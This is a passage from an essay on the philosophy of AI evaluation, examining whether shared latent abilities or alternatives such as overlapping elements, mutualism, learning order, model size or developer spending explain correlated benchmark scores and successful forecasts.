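For the 12 tests that correlate at 0.73, the old scores put little limit on how well the first component will predict a new test. Suppose a thirteenth test correlates at c with each of them. Mathematically, c can take any value from −0.87 to 0.87 (the limit is the square root of the first component's share of the variance, 0.75). If c is 0.8, the first component accounts for 85 per cent of the variation in the new scores. If c is 0, it accounts for none, although it summarizes the old scores equally well in both cases.

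So Ruan and colleagues could not have inferred from the variance formula or a low rank that their components would predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks. Such predictions don't always succeed, as the failure on the phonetic alphabet task shows.

An instrumentalist can answer that the old and new scores are related, so a formula that captures the relation will predict the new scores. That is true, but it only restates what the realist wants to explain. Van Fraassen would accept this, since he doesn't think every regularity needs an explanation in terms of something unobservable.

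In practice, though, instrumentalism gives less guidance about new kinds of tasks. Suppose a company wants to use the formula on a kind of task that nobody has tried it on. A realist has at least a rough rule, which is to expect the formula to work if the task draws on the same abilities and to fail if it doesn't. An instrumentalist can point to the formula's track record, but needs another way to decide which tasks are similar enough for that record to apply.

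Instrumentalists can try to explain why the predictions succeed on new tasks, which is a better response than refusing to. The new tasks may resemble the old ones so closely that the predictions were always likely to succeed, or something other than an ability may connect them. Either would make successful prediction more likely even without shared abilities.

### Between realism and instrumentalism

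Some philosophers want to keep talking about capabilities without claiming that they cause scores. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben 2026) revives a 1955 proposal by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. They held that a psychological term gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a web of lawful relations to other terms and to observations. On this view, "reasoning" means whatever stands in the right relations to memory, puzzle solving and so on.

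Freiesleben proposes building the network before any benchmarks. Researchers state which tasks belong to reasoning and how reasoning should relate to other capabilities. They might borrow from a well-supported theory of human abilities and expect reasoning to correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. They then design a benchmark for each task, define the reasoning score as a weighted average of the results, and check whether the expected correlations appear across many AI models. If they don't, researchers must change either the benchmarks or the network, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

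This requires more than a good summary, because the network also rules out some correlations. AI models could easily show those correlations anyway. When models that are good at one thing tend to be good at nearly everything, a test of emotional intelligence may well correlate with reasoning. Researchers would then have to decide whether the test is bad or whether "reasoning" means something different for AI models than for people.

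Borsboom, who thinks a test is valid only if the ability exists and causes the scores, objects that correlations are never enough, however large. He also doubts that a network can determine what a psychological term refers to. Freiesleben replies that psychologists can't give the same people hundreds of tests, but researchers can easily give them to an AI model, so the networks could be much richer. He also argues that if such causes exist, they should produce systematic correlations, so fitting the network is at least necessary. If they don't exist, the fit still gives us some justification for using the vocabulary.

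That seems a reasonable way to decide when to use the word "reasoning". But it doesn't settle whether a shared ability produces the correlations, since the same network could fit either way.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a different disagreement that is easy to confuse with this one. Realists in that paper's sense believe intelligence is a single universal capacity by which we can rank all intelligent systems, while pluralists believe in many capacities, each tied to a context, with no common scale. For example, desert ants find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. Landmarks would work better in a forest, and a pluralist sees no sense in asking which method is more intelligent.

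Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that believing intelligence is real and believing it is one thing are separate commitments. Someone could accept that AI models have several real abilities but reject a general one. Pluralists often regard the general factor in human intelligence as only an instrument, but they needn't say the same about narrower capacities such as an ant's ability to navigate, which is real.

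The forecasts count against the strongest form of pluralism. If no common scale made sense, a formula that compares AI models from 21 families shouldn't predict how they do on new tasks. A pluralist could reply that language models are much more alike than ants and people, so they are easier to compare.

According to Oldenburg and colleagues, pluralists attribute an AI model's success in many subjects to training data that contain enough statistical patterns for many kinds of text, not to a general ability to reason. On this view, models trained on more and better text would improve on many benchmarks at once, even if they learned a separate set of patterns for each.

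## Whether something other than a shared ability produces the correlations

Pluralists explain the correlations by saying that better training text improves many separate skills. This is only one of several alternatives to a shared ability. Psychologists have proposed others for over a century as alternatives to Spearman's general factor. For each one, a realist has to ask what it predicts that a shared ability does not.

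### Tests with overlapping ingredients

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, reproduced Spearman's pattern with dice. He and his students imitated a class of 36 boys taking ten tests. For each boy they threw 145 dice, and each test score was the total of a particular set of them. Of these dice, 109 counted towards one test only. The other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five of the ten. The expected correlation between two tests depends on how many dice they share:

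r = shared dice / √(dice in test 1 × dice in test 2)

One test used 20 dice and another used 21, with 5 in common, so they should correlate at 5 / √420, or 0.24. Thomson applied Spearman's criterion for a general factor, which should be about 1 if such a factor exists. For the dice it was 1.04 (a correction for sampling error can push it above 1). This showed only that Spearman's calculations couldn't distinguish general ability from overlapping factors, and Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction.

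Thomson had arranged these overlaps by hand. In later work he let each test draw at random from a large pool of small elements, which he called bonds. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) gives the derivation. Suppose there are N independent elements, each with a strength that varies between test-takers with variance 1. Test 1 uses a random fraction p₁ of the elements and test 2 uses a random fraction p₂. A test-taker's score is the sum of the strengths of the elements used.

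Variances of independent quantities add up, so the two scores have variances of about p₁N and p₂N. The tests have about p₁p₂N elements in common. Only these contribute to the covariance, which is therefore also p₁p₂N. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation:

r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

If two tests use 0.6 and 0.5 of the elements, their correlation is √0.30, or about 0.55. With 1,000 elements, the tests would use 600 and 500 and share about 300.

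A one-factor model with loadings of √0.6 and √0.5 gives exactly the same correlation. If any four tests are split into two pairs, the product of the two pairs' correlations is √(p₁p₂p₃p₄) for every possible split, so the data also pass the check that a fourth test makes possible. The match is exact only on average, because the elements are drawn at random. Chance would typically move the correlation of 0.55 by about 0.05 with 100 elements and by about 0.01 with 1,000.

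Tredoux objects that Thomson assumed general ability without admitting it. Any bond can contribute to any test, so in Tredoux's view the stock of bonds is general intelligence divided into parts. Tredoux also argues that the fraction of bonds a test draws on depends on what the test requires, not on chance.

The arithmetic partly supports him. Each test-taker's total across all N elements correlates with test 1 at √p₁, which is exactly the factor loading, and holding the total fixed makes the correlation between the tests disappear. But the total, like socioeconomic status, is calculated from its components and doesn't produce them. Two test-takers with the same total can be strong in quite different elements, and strengthening one element doesn't change the others. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, conclude that the two models are statistically indistinguishable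 but imply radically different views of how the brain works.

Shalizi's note *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests a test that doesn't rely on correlations. In a one-factor model, the expected scores of all test-takers lie along a line, however many tests there are. In Thomson's model, the expected scores can lie anywhere if there are more elements than tests. This difference would be easier to check in AI models than in people, because they can take hundreds of fresh versions of a test until the noise averages out. However, skills that only one test requires, which a factor model counts as error, would also move AI models off the line, so the test would rule out only a factor model without such skills.

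Thomson's model, unlike a shared-ability model, predicts that narrow tests should be poor measures of the general factor, because a test that uses few elements must have a low loading on it. But the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck pointed out that some very narrow tests have high loadings. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) repeats this objection and two others. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards are closely related tasks but correlate only modestly, while some tasks that seem unrelated correlate highly. Brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, whereas overlapping elements should make the impairment general. This last objection is also a difficulty for a single general ability, if brain damage can affect it.

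### Skills that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues propose their own alternative, mutualism, and introduce it with an analogy to lakes. Suppose ecologists find that lakes with clean water also have more fish and more kinds of plants. A factor analysis would produce a general factor of lake quality, but there need not be a single substance behind it, because clean water helps the plants and the plants help the fish.

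Their model of intelligence applies the same idea to mental processes such as memory and reasoning. Process i grows according to

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of the process, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own. Mᵢⱼ is the amount of help it gets from process j. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each process ends up at its own limit plus the help from all the others.

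In the main simulation there were 16 processes, every M was 0.05, and the limits varied independently between people. Solving the equations for this case gives

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

If every limit is 3, every process levels off at 12. If one person's limit for memory is 4, that person's memory ends up 1.14 higher and each of the other fifteen processes ends up 0.19 higher. These effects make any two processes correlate at 0.51, even though their limits are unrelated. When van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, the correlations were close to 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted well. They note that their model and the one-factor model are statistically equivalent in this case.

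So people can get the same high scores for different reasons. One person might have an unusually high limit for memory, another might have one for language, and a third might have no low limits.

Unlike the shared-ability explanation, mutualism predicts that the processes begin unrelated and that correlations build up as they grow. Van der Maas and colleagues cite a 1949 study in which test performance in the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with performance at 18. For AI models, the counterpart of development is training. Some developers publish copies of a model saved at many points during training, so researchers could check whether the correlations between skills start near zero and rise. They would have to choose easy tasks, because early in training a model scores at chance on most benchmarks, and chance scores would be uncorrelated whichever theory is right.

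A more direct check would be to train two AI models identically, except that one sees no program code. If learning to code helps a model learn mathematics, the model trained without code should be worse at mathematics too. Thomson's model predicts the same result if mathematics and coding share elements, so that result would be better evidence against a fixed general ability than for mutualism.

### Separate skills learned in the same order

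If every AI model learns skills in the same order, those skills can produce a perfect single scale without overlapping or helping each other. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest why models might share an order. They suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a network has either learned a given quantum or not. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, so networks should learn the most useful first. Performance then depends only on how many quanta a network has learned.

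In a hypothetical example with five such skills, a reading benchmark requires skills 1, 3 and 5, and a mathematics benchmark requires skills 2 and 4. The table shows which skills each of six AI models has learned, from none to all five (1 means learned).

| Skills learned | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Skill 4 | Skill 5 | Reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
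| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% | 100% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The benchmarks have no skill in common, but they correlate at 0.85. The number in the first column is only a count of the skills an AI model has learned, yet it predicts every other entry in the row without error, which no real capability index can do. An AI model that has learned four skills solves the harder mathematics problems because it has skill 4, and skills 1 to 3 contribute nothing.

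A one-factor model would fail here, even though one number explains the table completely. The correlation is 0.63 between skills 1 and 2 and 0.71 between skills 3 and 4, so their product is 0.45. The product is 0.22 for each of the other two ways of pairing these four skills, but a single factor would make all three products equal. A factor model assumes that scores rise linearly with the factor, but these scores rise in steps, so an analyst could find extra dimensions in the table.

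In Michaud and colleagues' model, how often text requires the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^−(α+1). They tested the model by training small networks on 500 artificial subtasks with α set to 0.4, so the first subtask came up about 25 times as often as the tenth. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while their average error fell smoothly. The order was less regular when the researchers varied the size of the network, possibly because its random starting values affected which subtasks it learned.

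Other researchers explain the order differently. In the "domino" model of *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), learning one skill allows the next to be learned. The paper notes that the quantization model accurately predicts how fast error falls with network size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training time. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) mentions further explanations, including one in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. Which explanation is right does not affect a score table, because any common order produces a scale.

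There is some evidence that real language models learn tasks in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks during the training of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task, and compared the order between models. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The models learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late. Two models from the same developer, one trained largely on code and the other on ordinary language, still had a correlation of 0.87.

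But the agreement dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues defined learning as reaching a certain fraction of the model's own best score. They also put all the tasks a model never learned in one group at the end, so tasks too hard for two models count as agreement between them.

The order also depended partly on what the tasks require. Liu and colleagues built some tasks by chaining simpler ones, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalizing it. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task came no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it came before one part and in 3 before both, which shouldn't happen if the parts are prerequisites.

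If the correlations come from a common order of learning, a network deliberately taught skill 5 first would solve the hardest reading problems while failing the easier ones, and it would improve at nothing else. A shared ability gives no reason to expect this. The scale would exist only as long as developers trained their models on similar text. A correlation of 0.81 leaves room for many exceptions, so a common order would produce an approximate scale rather than the perfect one in the table.

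### Kearns on parameter count

The correlations might also come from model size, measured by number of parameters. Kearns argues that the general factor in benchmark scores is mostly a stand-in for size. He used a public leaderboard's scores for 4,395 open models on 19 BBH subtasks, which cover sarcasm, logical deduction, tracking objects that people swap, and similar tasks. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64.

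In Thomson's model, tests that all draw on the same fraction p of the elements correlate at p, so each subtask would have to use about 64 per cent of the elements. That seems a lot for detecting sarcasm, though it is less strange if most of the elements are basics such as understanding English and following the question format.

Kearns first fitted an ordinary factor model with five factors. One factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the 19 subtasks shared, and 15 of them loaded more heavily on it than on any other factor. The logarithm of parameter count accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in this factor, nearly as much as the 52 per cent it accounted for in the subtask most closely related to size. Kearns draws the same conclusion about the general factor that the psychologists Ilić and Gignac found in 591 models in 2024, although size explained only a quarter of the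 variation in that factor.

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, combines a scaling law with a factor model. Each capability is a weight times the logarithm of the parameter count, plus a remainder that size doesn't explain. The scores then depend on the capabilities through S-shaped curves, with an allowance for guessing and an error term for each subtask.

Kearns compared versions that included or left out size and that used straight lines or curves. RMSEA, in the table below, measures misfit, so lower values are better.

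| Version | RMSEA | Share of common variance, largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines, without size | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Curves, without size | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Curves, with size (structured capabilities model) | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Adding size made the absolute fit slightly worse but improved Akaike's criterion from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better in Kearns's version). This is strong evidence for the undisputed claim that size helps predict the scores.

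The table doesn't support Kearns's conclusion that including size reveals the dominant factor to be "illusory". The factor also disappears in the version with curves and no information about size, so the curves must have removed it. As in the five-skill example, the number of dimensions depends on the assumed shape of the relation between ability and score. Size also accounts for 38, 55 and 42 per cent of the variation in the three largest factors of the structured capabilities model, so they are hardly independent of it. Kearns also allows the factors to correlate with each other, and a general factor could produce those correlations.

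He then tested the models' predictions by leaving out one subtask at a time. He estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted a formula to the lowest 80 per cent of the missing subtask's scores, and used it to predict the top 20 per cent. The average squared error, on rescaled scores, was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for the principal components that Ruan and colleagues use, and 3.56 for parameter count alone.

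Kearns's model beat the components on 12 of 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). A fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 19 tosses about 18 per cent of the time. One subtask, on reasoning about a sequence of events, accounts for about 70 per cent of the gap in average error. Without it, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99. So it isn't clear that factors predict better than components, but both predict much better than size.

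### Size as a rival and size as a cause

Even if model size causes much of the correlation, it might do so by increasing a shared ability. Children with more years of schooling do better in most subjects. Schooling might make them better at learning and reasoning in general, or it might teach them history and algebra separately. Knowing that schooling causes the correlation doesn't tell us which. Similarly, a larger network might have more of one ability that every benchmark requires, or it might have room for more separate skills. Kearns calls size an "upstream cause" of capabilities when he motivates his model, though he says his data can't establish causation.

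Size is a rival explanation to a shared ability only if it affects each skill separately and nothing else connects the skills. The correlation between two subtasks would then equal the product of their correlations with size. In Kearns's data, the subtask most closely related to size has a correlation of √0.52 with it, so two subtasks like that one would correlate at 0.52. Most subtasks are less closely related to size, so the average correlation between subtasks should be lower still, but it is 0.64. When Kearns subtracted the part of each score that size predicts, the average fell only to 0.48.

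Something besides parameter count must therefore connect the scores, but it could still be a form of scale. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains that on the quantization account, the number of skills a network learns, which it calls a "shared latent quantity", depends on both the network's size and the amount of distinct training text. Two networks of the same size could have been trained on very different amounts of distinct text, and the one trained on more would do better on everything. Correcting for parameter count wouldn't remove the resulting correlation between scores. Correcting for both size and amount of text might not be enough either, because the quality of the text also matters.

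Shared ancestry among models could have a similar effect. Leaderboards of open models contain many near-copies, since anyone can adapt an existing model slightly and submit it. If one good model has hundreds of near-copies, they will all do well on the same subtasks. Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models to 591 partly to remove near-copies, whereas Kearns dropped only models with missing results. Release date could also contribute to the correlations, and analysts can remove its effect much as Kearns removed the effect of size.

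The correlations will probably shrink as an analyst controls for more of these influences, but that doesn't count against realism about abilities. If size, data and training methods give AI models their abilities, then holding all of them fixed also holds the abilities fixed. The correlations would therefore disappear whether or not a shared ability linked these influences to the scores. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to change one thing in a model and see what else changes.

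### Deep and contingent worlds

Developers may also improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want all of them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well an AI model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take completely different work to improve. Companies with enough money do all that work, so scores still rise together.

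The correlations could have a common cause other than a shared ability, which is roughly the developer's budget. A company that can pay for twice as much specialized training data in every field will build models that do better in every field. This would satisfy Reichenbach's principle, which says that correlated variables have a common cause if neither causes the other. The models' scores would also pass most statistical tests for a general factor.

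The analysis applied principal components to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and AI models with at least eight scores. The first component had positive weights on all the benchmarks shown and captured about half the variance. The second component was barely larger than expected from random data. It had positive weights on tasks in which an AI model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights on video and image tests and the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. The five AI models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

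Epoch AI takes this "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. In a strictly deep world, a company couldn't have favored coding over mathematics, because the same ability would have improved both.

The evidence is slight. The component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI filled each gap in the table with an average of the five most similar cases, which could easily make the data look simpler than they are. A less extreme version of the deep world would also allow for such a component, since an AI model might have both a strong general ability and some specialized training.

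Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialized training material, such as simulated workplaces for particular industries, stronger evidence against a single shared ability. If one ability governed performance in every field, developers could presumably avoid this expense. But training on material from one field may also improve performance in others, and the spending alone doesn't show whether it does.

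### Improving one skill and testing the rest

An experiment could separate several of these explanations. Researchers would take an AI model, train it further on one narrow task until it improved substantially, and then give it a wide range of other benchmarks. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected effect on other benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Shared ability | Improvement in proportion to their loadings, if the training raised the ability itself |
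| Overlapping elements | Most improvement where the overlap with the trained task is greatest |
| Mutualism | Little change at first, then gradual improvement as general training continues |
| Common learning order | No improvement, and the AI model no longer fits the scale |
| Size affecting each skill separately | No improvement, because the size is the same |
| Developers improving separate abilities together | No improvement until the developer works on those abilities too |

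Widespread improvement would count against the last three explanations, but it wouldn't distinguish a shared ability from Thomson's elements. If tests draw their elements completely at random, strengthening all the elements one test uses also improves the other tests in proportion to their loadings. Training would reveal only unequal overlaps, such as when training on geometry helps with algebra much more than with poetry.

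A lack of improvement would be harder to interpret, because a realist could say that the training taught the AI model a trick for one task and left its ability unchanged, much as memorizing past exam papers doesn't make a student more intelligent. To avoid that excuse, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with many tasks and decide beforehand how much improvement elsewhere a shared ability should produce.

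Epoch AI proposes a test that requires no training, which is to check whether scores on a benchmark of some unusual skill follow general capability, using questions that haven't leaked into training data. If the correlations arise only because developers improve many skills at once, these scores shouldn't follow it, because no developer has worked on that skill. It is hard to know what is unusual for an AI model, since outsiders can't see what it was trained on. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make the published ones a biased sample.

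## How demanding the successful predictions were

Until researchers run experiments like these, the case for shared abilities depends mainly on successful forecasts. Some were much harder to get right than others, and a forecast that any competent method would have got right is poor evidence of an ability.

### Prediction and accommodation

It is no surprise when a theory fits the data it was built to fit. Philosophers call this accommodation and contrast it with prediction, in which a theory fits data that were not used to build it. Many count prediction as better evidence, though some see no difference, and others hold that only predicted data can support a hypothesis at all. *State of the field*, an article on why novel prediction matters, discusses a scientist who falsely claims to have predicted her results. This seems dishonest, and a natural explanation is that she is claiming more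 support for her theory than she has.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain the difference by overfitting. The five invented AI models A to E show how it works. They scored 20, 45, 40, 70 and 80 in mathematics and 50, 55, 65, 75 and 70 in reading. A straight line through these scores misses every reading score by a few points. A curve with five adjustable numbers,

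reading = a + bm + cm² + dm³ + em⁴,

where m is the mathematics score, can pass through all five points exactly. But for a sixth AI model with 90 in mathematics, the line forecasts a reading score of 77 and the curve forecasts −27. The perfect fit was worthless.

Researchers who correctly predict new scores have probably avoided overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when researchers don't guard against overfitting in another way, such as by penalizing extra parameters, as Akaike's formula does. Ruan and colleagues' preregistered forecasts were predictions in the philosophers' sense, so their success suggests that the formulas weren't overfitted.

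None of this helps the realist much yet. A formula that doesn't overfit is a good forecasting tool, which is all an instrumentalist wants. A forecast favours abilities only if it would probably have failed had they not existed. The obvious way to check is to build a predictor that doesn't include abilities and test it on the same forecasts.

### Five kinds of novelty

Forecasts can be new in several ways. The table runs roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

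| What is new | Example | How it could succeed without shared abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from a known benchmark | Held-out mathematics questions in *Beyond Scores* | The new questions resemble the old ones |
| AI models | Ruan and colleagues' forecasts for stronger and later models | Developers keep using similar recipes |
| Benchmarks | Ho and colleagues' forecasts of METR's time horizons | The benchmarks test overlapping skills |
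| Kinds of task | Ruan and colleagues' forecasts for agents | Developers improve many skills at once |
| Ways of building AI models | Reasoning models, which learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer | Hardest to explain without something that the old and new designs share |

Ruan and colleagues' later models all came out before OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, appeared in September 2024, so they are not an example of the last kind.

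The predictions in the middle rows are also less impressive than they look. Ruan and colleagues left the target tasks out of their components, but they still needed weaker models' scores on those tasks to fit each formula. Ho and colleagues likewise used some of METR's horizons to forecast the others. Forecasting results on a benchmark with no existing scores is much harder.

Even a benchmark without any scores may closely resemble an old one. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) lists a lack of similar benchmarks as one possible source of error when predicting a benchmark's scores from those of others.

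### Estimating a score from fifty questions

Benchmarks can require a lot of computation. Running a single collection of tests on one model with 176 billion parameters took 4,200 hours of processor time. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate an AI model's full score from a few of its answers. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 of these methods on 19 benchmarks, using complete results from at least 84 AI models for each benchmark.

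The easy version used a random quarter of the AI models as targets and the rest to fit each method. The hard version used the weakest half to fit the methods and the strongest 30 per cent as targets. In both versions, the methods had each target's answers to only 50 questions. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Similar AI models | Stronger AI models |
|---|---|---|
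| Plain average of 50 random answers | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random answers | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Principal components | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Item response model | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Item response model mixed with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected average | 3.3 | 4.0 |

For similar AI models, the regression predicted better than the item response models, although it includes no variable for ability. It only captures which answers tend to go with a high total score. Success in predicting results for similar AI models is therefore no reason to believe in abilities.

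The order reverses for the stronger AI models. The regression's error more than quadruples, while the item response models, which do estimate an ability, get only a little worse. That gives realists some support. But neither method beat the plain average, which requires no data on other AI models. Only the corrected average did, which adjusts the plain average if other AI models' results suggest that the 50 questions were easier or harder than the rest.

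Principal components did worse than the regression here, which is surprising given how well they worked for Ruan and colleagues. One likely reason is the number of adjustable weights. The regression has 50, but on a benchmark with 84 AI models, they are fitted to only the weaker 42. Ruan and colleagues fitted three weights and a constant to 47 AI models. Their inputs were also whole benchmark scores, which are much less noisy than single answers. That may also be why components did fairly well in Kearns's tests.

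Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that nearly all the methods did worse as the target model's pattern of right and wrong answers became less similar to those of the AI models used for fitting. They conclude that benchmark prediction fails when people need it most, when a new AI model is better than all earlier ones.

### When better text prediction doesn't help

A different set of failures concerns forecasts from loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 tasks in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*. They checked whether performance on each task followed a simple formula,

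performance = a·exp(cx) + b,

where x measures how well the model predicts a chosen sample of text. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, performance got worse as loss improved, went up and down, jumped suddenly, was very noisy, or showed no trend.

Small changes in the set-up greatly affected the results. The researchers compared models trained on two text collections, RedPajama and C4. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when the researchers measured loss on C4's web pages, but worse when they measured it on program code. On HellaSwag, the two sets of models looked equal when loss was measured on the web pages, and the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code. Results on one test of common sense followed a clean curve in one research group's experiments and an irregular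 one in another's. The groups' methods differed in several details, including the number of answer choices.

These aren't failures of latent abilities, because loss is not an estimate of ability. But the tasks on which better models did worse are a problem for the theory of a general factor, since every test is supposed to depend on it positively. Lourie and colleagues' results are also a reason not to generalize from a few predictable tasks. Ruan and colleagues left two very hard benchmarks out of their update, and a forecast might well have failed on benchmarks like those.

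### Scales written before the scores

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to forecast results on unseen benchmarks. It starts from the questions instead of the scores, with 18 rubrics that grade what a question demands from 0 (nothing) to 5 and above. Nature published a later version in April 2026.

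Eleven rubrics cover mental capacities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without calling for more ability. The researchers added a nineteenth number for how unlikely a guess is to be right.

A psychology test asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has moved it in her absence. That question might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with quantities. The levels also have a rough meaning outside AI. In the supplement to the Nature version, Zhou and colleagues tie level l to a group of 10ˡ people, so a group of about 1,000 should have a better than 95 per cent chance of including someone who answers a level 3 question correctly.

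GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. On a sample that five people had also rated, its agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The researchers then gave all the questions to 15 language models.

To measure an AI model's ability on one scale, they use only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one that scale measures. They fit an S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers at each level, and the ability is the level at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, got 62 per cent of 3,785 such questions on natural science right, and its measured ability was 4.3.

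Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that 62 per cent to below 40, but the ability would still be 4.3. Unlike a factor or a principal component, the ability also doesn't depend on which other AI models took the test.

The profiles look sensible, with larger models scoring higher on knowledge and reasoning models doing especially well in logic and mathematics. More surprisingly, reasoning models also do better at understanding other minds, but only about 300 questions tested this.

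### Demands against predictors without abilities

For each AI model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many simple decision trees. It uses a question's 19 numbers to estimate the chance that the AI model will answer correctly. They compared it with a predictor that used a list of numbers reflecting the meaning of the words in the question. They also compared it with a language model with 8 billion parameters that they trained further to predict success from the question's text. The supplement adds a much simpler comparison, a single rating from GPT-4o of each question's difficulty on a scale from 1 to 5.

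The table shows the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The averages give more weight to AI models that answered more questions correctly.

| Information used | New questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, through a trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Meanings of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
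| Only unusualness, length and guessing | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| All except those three | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

For new questions from known benchmarks, the trained language model predicted exactly as well as the rubrics. It took 300 hours of processor time for each AI model, compared with four seconds for the random forest, but this difference is not evidence about whether abilities exist.

The rubrics predict better than the other methods when whole benchmarks are new. Word meanings no longer help with prediction there, probably because they had helped mainly by identifying which benchmark a question came from. The rubrics also give more reliable probabilities. On new benchmarks, their forecasts differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained language model.

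The choice of classification also mattered. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning goals into six levels, reached an AUC of only about 0.6 on new tasks and new benchmarks. Leaving out the three features of the rubrics that have little to do with ability lowers the AUC by only 0.01 or 0.02, so the rubrics' success isn't mainly due to those features.

The single difficulty rating is a stronger baseline than the more sophisticated ones. It does worst of all on new questions, but its performance barely drops on new benchmarks, where it beats the trained language model. So the 18 scales improve on one crude rating by about 0.05, which is a real improvement but much smaller than the comparison with word meanings suggests.

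The rubrics' advantage nearly disappears for reasoning models. Among the nine conventional models, the rubrics have an unweighted average AUC of 0.77 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.69 for both the trained language model and the difficulty rating. Among the six reasoning models, the rubrics average 0.70, the trained language model 0.68 and the difficulty rating 0.69. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough for strong reasoning models to fail, and to gaps in the combinations of demands that their benchmarks cover. Both explanations are plausible, but each forest was trained on thousands of results from the same reasoning model it was predicting, which made the task easier than predicting the results of a kind of AI model that nobody has tested.

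### Whether the explanation is causal

Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their method allows "causal" explanation. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an introduction to the method, similarly refers to "underlying capabilities that drive their performance". In the researchers' example, an AI model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the model will fail, and explain the failure by its second ability being too low for the question.

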